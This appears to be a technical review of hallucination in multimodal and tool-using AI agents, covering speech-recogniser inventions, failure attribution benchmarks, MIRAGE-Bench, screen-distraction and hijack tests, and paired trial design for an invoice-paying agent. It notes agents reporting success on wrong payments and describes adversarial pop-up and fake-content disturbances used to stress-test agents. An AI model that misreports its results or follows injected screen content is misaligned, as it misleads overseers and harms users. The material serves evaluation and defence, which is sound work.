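AVHBench's clips last about ten seconds, and its questions don't cover the order of events. In longer videos, a model can invent an event, miss one, or put real events in the wrong order. VidHalluc, a 2025 benchmark, covers these timing errors. *SVHalluc* (2026) tests whether models can match speech with the picture in meaning and timing. It finds that models that handle each input well alone still fail to combine them reliably. For long recordings, *OmniHalluc-L* (2026) offers a benchmark and a defence that perturbs the inputs to calibrate how far an answer can be relied on.

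Perturbation could also reveal whether a model uses the order of frames. Suppose an agent reports that a payment confirmation appeared after the user pressed "Pay". If it gives the same report when the frames run backwards, it has probably inferred the order from what normally happens.

No check of this kind can restore a frame that the model never received. Programs usually pass on only some of a video's frames. Deng and colleagues, for instance, took two per second with a maximum of 768, which covers 6.4 minutes at the full rate. Spread over an hour, 768 frames are 4.7 seconds apart. If an event lasts $d$ seconds and the frames are $\Delta$ seconds apart, the chance that at least one frame shows it is

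$$P(\text{captured}) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{d}{\Delta}\right).$$

An error message that stays on the screen for one second would appear in the sample only 21% of the time. If two things change between two sampled frames, the next frame shows both results but not which came first.

A verifier that receives the same 768 frames can't see what happened between them either. If it reports that no error message appeared, that holds only for the sampled frames. As when cropping an invoice, the program should return to the original file and take more frames around the moment in question. Ten seconds at ten frames per second is only 100 frames, and a beep on the soundtrack may show where to look. The program should use the extra frames for questions about what was visible, because in Baid and colleagues' test extra frames made answers about sound worse.

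### Transcripts of words nobody said

AVHBench leaves out speech, where a model can make the more basic error of transcribing sentences that nobody spoke. The best-known study of this error, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection made for research on language disorders. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of those, 38%, or roughly 50 clips, were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

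During a pause, a speech recogniser has little to go on except what people usually say. Later studies therefore tested recordings with no speech at all, where the correct transcript is empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on such recordings and compiled its most common hallucinations into a list that a program can use as a filter. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the inputs. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on a different set of recordings, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of sounds.

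Newer speech recognisers also hallucinate. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for the paper's own model, which was trained to recognise uncertain signals. Activation steering, which is also used for images, works here too. Aparin and colleagues used it to cut Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusts a few attention heads and reports a reduction of more than 80% without such a loss.

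Most recordings that matter contain speech, which is harder to study than silence or noise. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark invented words in seven speech recognisers' transcripts of 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Depending on the recogniser, between 21.4% and 43.8% of the transcripts contained invented words. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed.

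A second recogniser is a limited check, because two recognisers can agree on a word that nobody said. Thirteen inventions, including "okay", "thank you" and "yeah", appeared in the output of all seven recognisers. Inventions are also difficult to detect. The best detector for Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the transcripts with inventions, and only 53.9% of its alarms were correct.

### Voice agents that act on a transcript

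In many voice agents, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a language model then uses it to choose a tool call. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, measured how transcription errors affect that choice, using 594 requests in synthetic speech and a language model with 7 billion parameters. With correct transcripts, the agent made the right call, or rightly made none, in 82.3% of cases. With transcripts from three recognisers, this fell to between 71.9% and 74.9%. Whisper had the lowest word error rate, 6.3%, but the agent still scored 7.4 percentage points lower with its transcripts than with correct ones.

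The average number of wrong words is a poor measure of the damage they do. Wang and colleagues made one small edit at a time to the transcripts of 210 requests, for example changing a temperature of 22 degrees to 32.

| Edited part | Net loss of correct actions |
|---|---|
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 points |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 points |
| Number | 21.9 points |
| Negation, such as "not" | 25.7 points |

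These edits represent misheard words in general, not only invented ones. They are hard for the agent to notice because a request for 32 degrees is as sensible as one for 22.

Voice models that process sound directly, without a separate transcript, also call tools when they shouldn't. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), GPT-Realtime-1.5 refrained from calling a tool in 73.1% of the cases that needed none, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live in 58.8% and Qwen3-Omni in 43.9%. Some of the needless calls may be unrelated to hearing, since a model can also make them when it reads a request.

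Tests of whole conversations are closer to real use. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), twelve systems authenticated the caller in 60% to 93% of conversations, although some of the failures were conversations that never finished. Asking the caller to repeat a detail doesn't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes telecom and retail agents that misrecognised phone numbers given in the format they had requested, and some that failed even when customers spelled out their names.

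Evidence gates are also vulnerable to invented speech because they trust the user's instruction, which in a voice agent is a transcript. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I pay 7,480 euros?" and the user pauses to find the invoice. If the recogniser fills the pause with "okay" or "yes", both common inventions in Barański and colleagues' data, the gate receives a confirmation the user never gave.

The gate should therefore take confirmation of a payment from a button. If only speech is available, it could accept a "yes" only when a separate detector finds that someone was speaking at that moment. Such detectors also make mistakes, and *τ-Voice* (2026) lists failures to notice speech among voice agents' errors. But repeating a missed "yes" is better than risking 7,480 euros on an invented one.

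## Finding the step at which a run went wrong: AgentHallu

Suppose a voice agent pays 7,480 euros for an invoice of 1,480. The cause could be a misread digit, a "yes" in the transcript that the user never said, or a bad plan, and each needs a different defence. Attribution means finding the step at which a failed run went wrong and explaining why. It can show a developer which defence was missing, but it comes too late to stop the payment.

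In January 2026, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, published a test of how well language models can do this. They divide a run into steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation of the result. The responsible step $t^*$ is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : y(\tau) \ne y^{\text{true}} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)}) = y^{\text{true}}\,\},$$

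where $y(\tau)$ is the answer of the original run and $y(\tau^{(t)})$ is the answer the agent would reach if it continued from a corrected step $t$. In one example, an agent confuses three regions in step 1 and passes the wrong labels to a Python program. The program works properly and the answer is still wrong, so step 1 is responsible.

### 693 runs and five categories

The runs come from seven agent frameworks, the software that connects a language model to its tools. They average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43. Of the 693 runs, 443 contain a hallucination and 250 do not. Liu and colleagues sort the hallucinations by where they enter:

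- Planning: the agent introduces a false fact or sets subgoals that don't fit the task.
- Retrieval: it searches for the wrong thing, finds wrong information or summarises it wrongly.
- Reasoning: it draws a wrong conclusion or miscalculates.
- Human interaction: it passes on a user's incorrect message.
- Tool use: it omits a necessary call, makes a needless one, gives a tool the wrong values or starts calls that conflict.

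Ten annotators labelled the runs with the help of solutions and suggestions from language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on whether a run contained a hallucination in 98.9% of cases, but on which step was responsible in only 77.9%. Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation, so a model that names a different step than the annotators chose isn't always wrong.

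### Results for the 13 models

The table shows how often each model named the responsible step when it received the whole run at once.

| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 43.8% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9% | 28.1% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 35.0% |
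| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 30.5% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.3% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 19.5% | 28.8% | 41.1% | 8.7% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.9% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 7.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 28.1% | 17.0% | 23.3% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.5% | 1.2% | 15.3% | 12.3% | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.5% | 3.7% | 9.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% | 7.7% |
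| Llama 3.3-70B | 10.5% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 5.5% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Random guessing | 9.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |

Tool use was the hardest category for all five commercial models, and GPT-5 did worse on it than random guessing. The paper's abstract gives 11.6% for tool use beside the best model's 41.1%, but the 11.6% is an average across the five commercial models. Liu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to track how tools change the environment. The low scores matter for the invoice agent because typing 7,480 into a bank's form amounts to calling a tool with a wrong value.

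The models were also poor at deciding whether a run contained any hallucination. GPT-5 judged 70.6% of runs correctly, while a program that always answered "yes" would have got 63.9% right.

The benchmark is hard by design, so these scores do not estimate accuracy on ordinary failures. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judged every run, and the researchers discarded the runs on which all four agreed. As with B-Clean, the models used to select the test cases were also evaluated on them. Removing the runs that were easy for all four probably lowered their scores more than those of the other nine models.

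Showing the models a run one step at a time and asking after each step whether a hallucination had occurred raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 19.0% to 35.9%. With this method, GPT-5 used 25,454 tokens per run, 3.4 times as many as before.

Liu and colleagues report that the average accuracy of three models fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of 11 or more. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 23.9%. Part of this decline comes from having more steps to choose from, since a random guess is right 20% of the time among five steps and 7% among fifteen. Whatever the cause, longer runs are harder to diagnose, and many real tasks are much longer than the ones tested.

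### Failures that a text log cannot explain

AgentHallu covers text only, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. In a text log of the wrong payment, every entry would show 7,480 euros, so a reader couldn't spot the error without the invoice.

*Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, adds images and video. Its builders replay a successful run exactly up to a certain step and then inject an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if the error turns success into failure, so the responsible step is known. *DeFA* (2026) tested models on 70 image runs and 30 video runs from this benchmark. With plain step-by-step judging, Qwen3.8-Max named the exact step in 64% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 61%, but they identified the type of error in only 33% and 32%. These models are newer than those in AgentHallu, and an injected error may stand out more than a natural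 one, so the higher scores don't show that images make attribution easier.

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used natural failures from 163 runs by simulated robots, with a median of 11 steps, and 107 runs by agents operating computers, with a median of 167. In one run, the agent misreads a grade B on a worksheet as an A at step 26. It therefore applies an allowance of 100% instead of 80% at step 75 and enters an inflated amount at step 83. The click at step 83 does what the agent intended, and the error is the misreading 57 steps earlier.

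The annotators needed an image to establish at least one critical fact in 145 of the 270 runs. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol with tools for searching the record, scored 39.3 out of 100 for locating the fault (with partial credit for close answers) and 35.6 for classifying it. It scored 40.6 for explaining how the error spread, but 34 of those points came from a rating of whether the explanation fitted the evidence, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself helped to produce the ratings. Its F1 was 15.0 out of 100 for naming the affected steps and 2.9 for the links between them. A convincing explanation of a failure is therefore weak evidence that the system named the right steps.

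Removing all the images lowered the classification score by 6.7 points on the runs that required visual evidence and raised it by 0.4 on the others. The effect on locating the fault was less clear, as the score for that fell by 2.1 points on the runs that required visual evidence and by 3.7 on the others.

### What a multimodal record must contain

*CUADebug* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures of computer-use agents, gives the diagnosing model a screenshot from before and after the action at each step. These screenshots are a good basis for a record, but the developer also needs the claim that connects the image to the action.

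| Item | What to keep for the invoice | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Image or sound | The exact pixels the model received, and the original file | Whether shrinking the screenshot made the digit illegible |
| Claim | "The amount due is 7,480 euros", with its place on the page | Whether the model misread the amount or read another field |
| Action | The text typed, the coordinates of each click and the time | Whether the action followed from the claim |
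| Outcome | The bank's record of the transfer, and the next screenshot | Whether money moved, and how much |

The record needs the screenshot itself, because a description alone would repeat the original misreading. A voice agent's record needs the audio as well as the transcript. If the record links claims to actions, a developer can also calculate how often unsupported claims lead to unsafe actions, which is the measure used to test evidence gates.

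### MIRAGE-Bench: stopping a run at the risky moment

Agents rarely repeat a run exactly, so a hallucination in one run may not appear in the next. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing only the next action. It counts an action as hallucinated if the action is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run or what the agent currently observes. The benchmark is unrelated to mirages about missing images.

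In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to send different passwords to Mike and Mark. Its click on Mark's name fails, so the chat with Mike stays open. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

To turn such a moment into a repeatable test, the researchers took these steps:

1. They ran agents in six environments on tasks likely to produce a risky situation, such as an impossible goal, a failed click or a question the agent couldn't answer.
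2. They selected steps at which the risk was present and the agent had enough information to respond correctly.
3. They saved the complete input at that step, including the instructions, the history and the current observation.
4. In some cases, a language model, o4-mini, rewrote part of the observation to create further versions.
5. Each tested model received the saved input and wrote its reasoning and its next action.

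Another call to o4-mini scores the response, giving 2 for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucinated one. If a colleague asks which department organised a meeting and the agent doesn't know, asking the user scores 2, while inventing "Engineering" scores 0. Searching elsewhere for the answer scores 1, because there is no way to tell from a frozen test whether the search would have succeeded.

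The hallucination rate is the share of actions scored zero, and the utility score is the average score on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 33.9% and a utility score of 0.569. If an incomplete action counts as half a faithful one, about 48% of its actions were faithful and 18% were incomplete. Among the models that completed the test, the hallucination rate ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1-70B. Rates were higher for impossible goals, between 41% and 65%.

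In a sample of 160 responses, o4-mini agreed with human annotators on 75.6%. That agreement rate is high enough to show that hallucinated actions were common, but too low to rank models whose scores differ by a few points.

Freezing the input makes comparisons fair because every model faces the same situation, but it also ends the test before the consequences of the model's action appear. An agent might notice on the next screen that it was writing to Mike, or it might send him more passwords. Zhang and colleagues call for tests that let the run continue and for multimodal tests.

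Pop-ups show why the multimodal tests are necessary. MIRAGE-Bench presents pop-ups as text in the accessibility tree, and no model's hallucination rate on them exceeded 15%. Agents that look at screenshots have much more trouble with pop-ups.

### Harmless disturbances on the screen

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,198 tests, each with one screenshot containing a pop-up, a fake search result, a fake product or chat messages that suggested a different action. In the main experiment, this content was irrelevant to the user's goal, and nobody was attacking the agent.

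GPT-4o chose a correct action in 74.3% of cases and followed the distraction in 9.1%, averaged over the four kinds of screen. GLM-4v was correct in 36.7% and distracted in 28.4%. SeeClick, a model specialised for operating screens, was distracted least often, in 6.8% of cases, but was correct in only 31.8%. Nearly half of its actions matched no valid action on the screen, so its low distraction rate is little evidence that it can ignore distractions.

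Giving the models a text list of the available actions often made distraction worse. On the pop-up screens, it raised GPT-4o's distraction rate from 6.5% to 26.0%. A defence that translates the screen into text may therefore help an agent find the buttons but also make it more likely to press the wrong one.

In *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agents carry on working after the disturbance. The benchmark applies nine kinds of disturbance to 369 tasks in a live desktop environment, making 3,321 tests, and a program checks the final state of the computer. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.2% of the undisturbed tasks and averaged 18.1% across the nine disturbances. The paper reports the average under disturbance as 18.7%, but that figure includes the undisturbed result.

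The researchers also tested a defence in which they trained the agent on disturbed screens and added an "onlooker", a second agent that summarises changes on the screen and checks the starting conditions.

| Condition | Without the defence | With the defence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 24.2% | 27.8% | 3.6 |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% | 11.2 |
| Login request | 10.5% | 20.2% | 9.7 |
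| Changed screen resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% | 0.8 |
| Average of the other six | 21.8% | 24.5% | 2.7 |
| Average of all nine disturbances | 18.1% | 22.3% | 4.2 |

The defended agent did better even without disturbances, so the 4.2-point gain doesn't come entirely from resisting them. For disturbances other than pop-ups and login requests, the average gain was 2.4 points, less than on the undisturbed tasks. The login result may also be partly due to the onlooker's ability to request a restart of the environment, which an agent at a real bank wouldn't have.

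Sun and colleagues trained the agent on 128 tasks from the benchmark, which would inflate the results if the test included the same tasks. In the main comparison, the undefended agent also doesn't get the extra computation that the onlooker uses. The pop-up result is promising but needs a fairer test.

### How a 1% error grows over 50 steps

An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its steps may look reliable. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 steps is

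$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 1 - 0.605 = 0.395,$$

or about 39%. For the median computer task in Fine-MFA, with 167 steps, it would be 81%. Some of these mistakes do no harm, and an agent can correct others, so this is not the share of runs that fail.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent, however, because they involve the same documents and later steps use what the agent wrote in earlier ones. Suppose 90 of 100 runs have clear scans, on which the agent makes no mistakes, and 10 have blurred scans, on which it makes a mistake in 10% of steps. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of the runs contain a mistake. A company therefore can't predict from an error rate per step how many payments will go wrong.

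Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents and studied how errors persist. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A single misreading can therefore damage dozens of later steps.

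The dependence also reduces the amount of information in a test. With $N$ runs of $m$ steps each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors in any two steps of a run, the equivalent number of independent steps is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

In the example with the scans, $\rho$ is 0.09, so the 5,000 steps in 100 runs give about as much information as 920 independent steps. For a question about payments, the unit is the whole run. If a test finds no wrong payment in 100 runs, the sample size for the Wilson limit is 100, not 5,000.

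### A trial of a defence for the invoice agent

Suppose a company wants to know whether having a second agent inspect each invoice prevents wrong payments. A useful trial could have 200 tasks. In 140 of them, the agent should pay the invoice. In the other 60, it should hold the payment or ask for help because the attachment is missing, a digit is unreadable or the amount differs from the purchase order. Some tasks of both kinds would include a pop-up or a changed screen resolution.

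Three versions of the agent would attempt every task: the plain agent, the agent with the inspector, and a single agent with as much computation as the inspected one. If the inspector raises the average from 20,000 to 60,000 tokens per task, the single agent also gets 60,000. It could use them to read each invoice several times and take a majority vote. The tests of InEx did not control for extra computation in this way.

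The agents should work in a live copy of the bank's system, which ordinary software resets to the same state before each attempt. Testing agents on frozen moments is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but only a live run shows whether an agent recovers, pays twice or gives up.

The result should come from the test bank's ledger, because an agent that misread the amount will report success without detecting its error. Sometimes no agent writes the final report. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 of them a content filter had stopped the model that coordinated the others. The surrounding software then issued a final answer itself.

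### Comparing the same tasks in pairs

Because every version attempts the same tasks, the company can compare results task by task. A result is right if the agent pays the correct amount once or withholds a payment it shouldn't make. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Single agent right | Single agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected agent right | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Inspected agent wrong | 8 | 48 | 56 |
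| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The inspected agent was right on 72% of tasks and the single agent on 64%. The 168 tasks on which both were right or both were wrong don't favour either version. On the other 32, the inspected agent won 24 times and lost 8 times. If the two were equally good, each of these tasks would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

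$$2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{32}{k}\Big/\,2^{32} = 0.007,$$

or 0.7%. If each version had worked on a different set of 200 tasks with the same totals, the corresponding chance would be about 9%, and the company couldn't be nearly as confident. Pairing helps because it removes the differences in difficulty between the two sets.

The company should make the same table separately for the invoices to pay and the payments to withhold. Suppose all 24 wins are among the 60 payments to withhold and all 8 losses among the 140 invoices to pay. The inspector then lowers the unsafe action rate by 40 percentage points but also lowers benign success by 5.7 points, a drop that may be too large for a company that pays mostly routine invoices.

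Repeating each task several times gives a better estimate of the agent's performance on it, because models often respond differently to the same input. The repeats still count as one task in the analysis. Similarly, AgentHijack's 3,321 tests are 369 tasks, each run under nine conditions, and a task that is difficult without a pop-up will probably be difficult with one.

Zhao and colleagues ran live paired trials of this kind to see whether a better diagnosis helps an agent recover. Five models resumed each failed run just before its responsible step, and each task's own program checked the result. Each model received the correct step and type of error, either alone or with the evidence and an account of how the error had spread. On the runs that required visual evidence, the extra information raised success from 32.8% to 35.3%.

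That is a net gain of 18 out of 725 pairs. The success rates don't show how many pairs changed in each direction, and if more than about 84 changed in total, a net gain of 18 would be within the range expected by chance. The pairs aren't fully independent, because the same 145 runs appear once for each model. Both conditions included a correct diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't show how many runs a second attempt without one would have rescued. Even when told the fault, the models failed about two-thirds of the time. One model, told that its mistake was choosing a plate instead of a plum, opened the refrigerator and moved the plate again.
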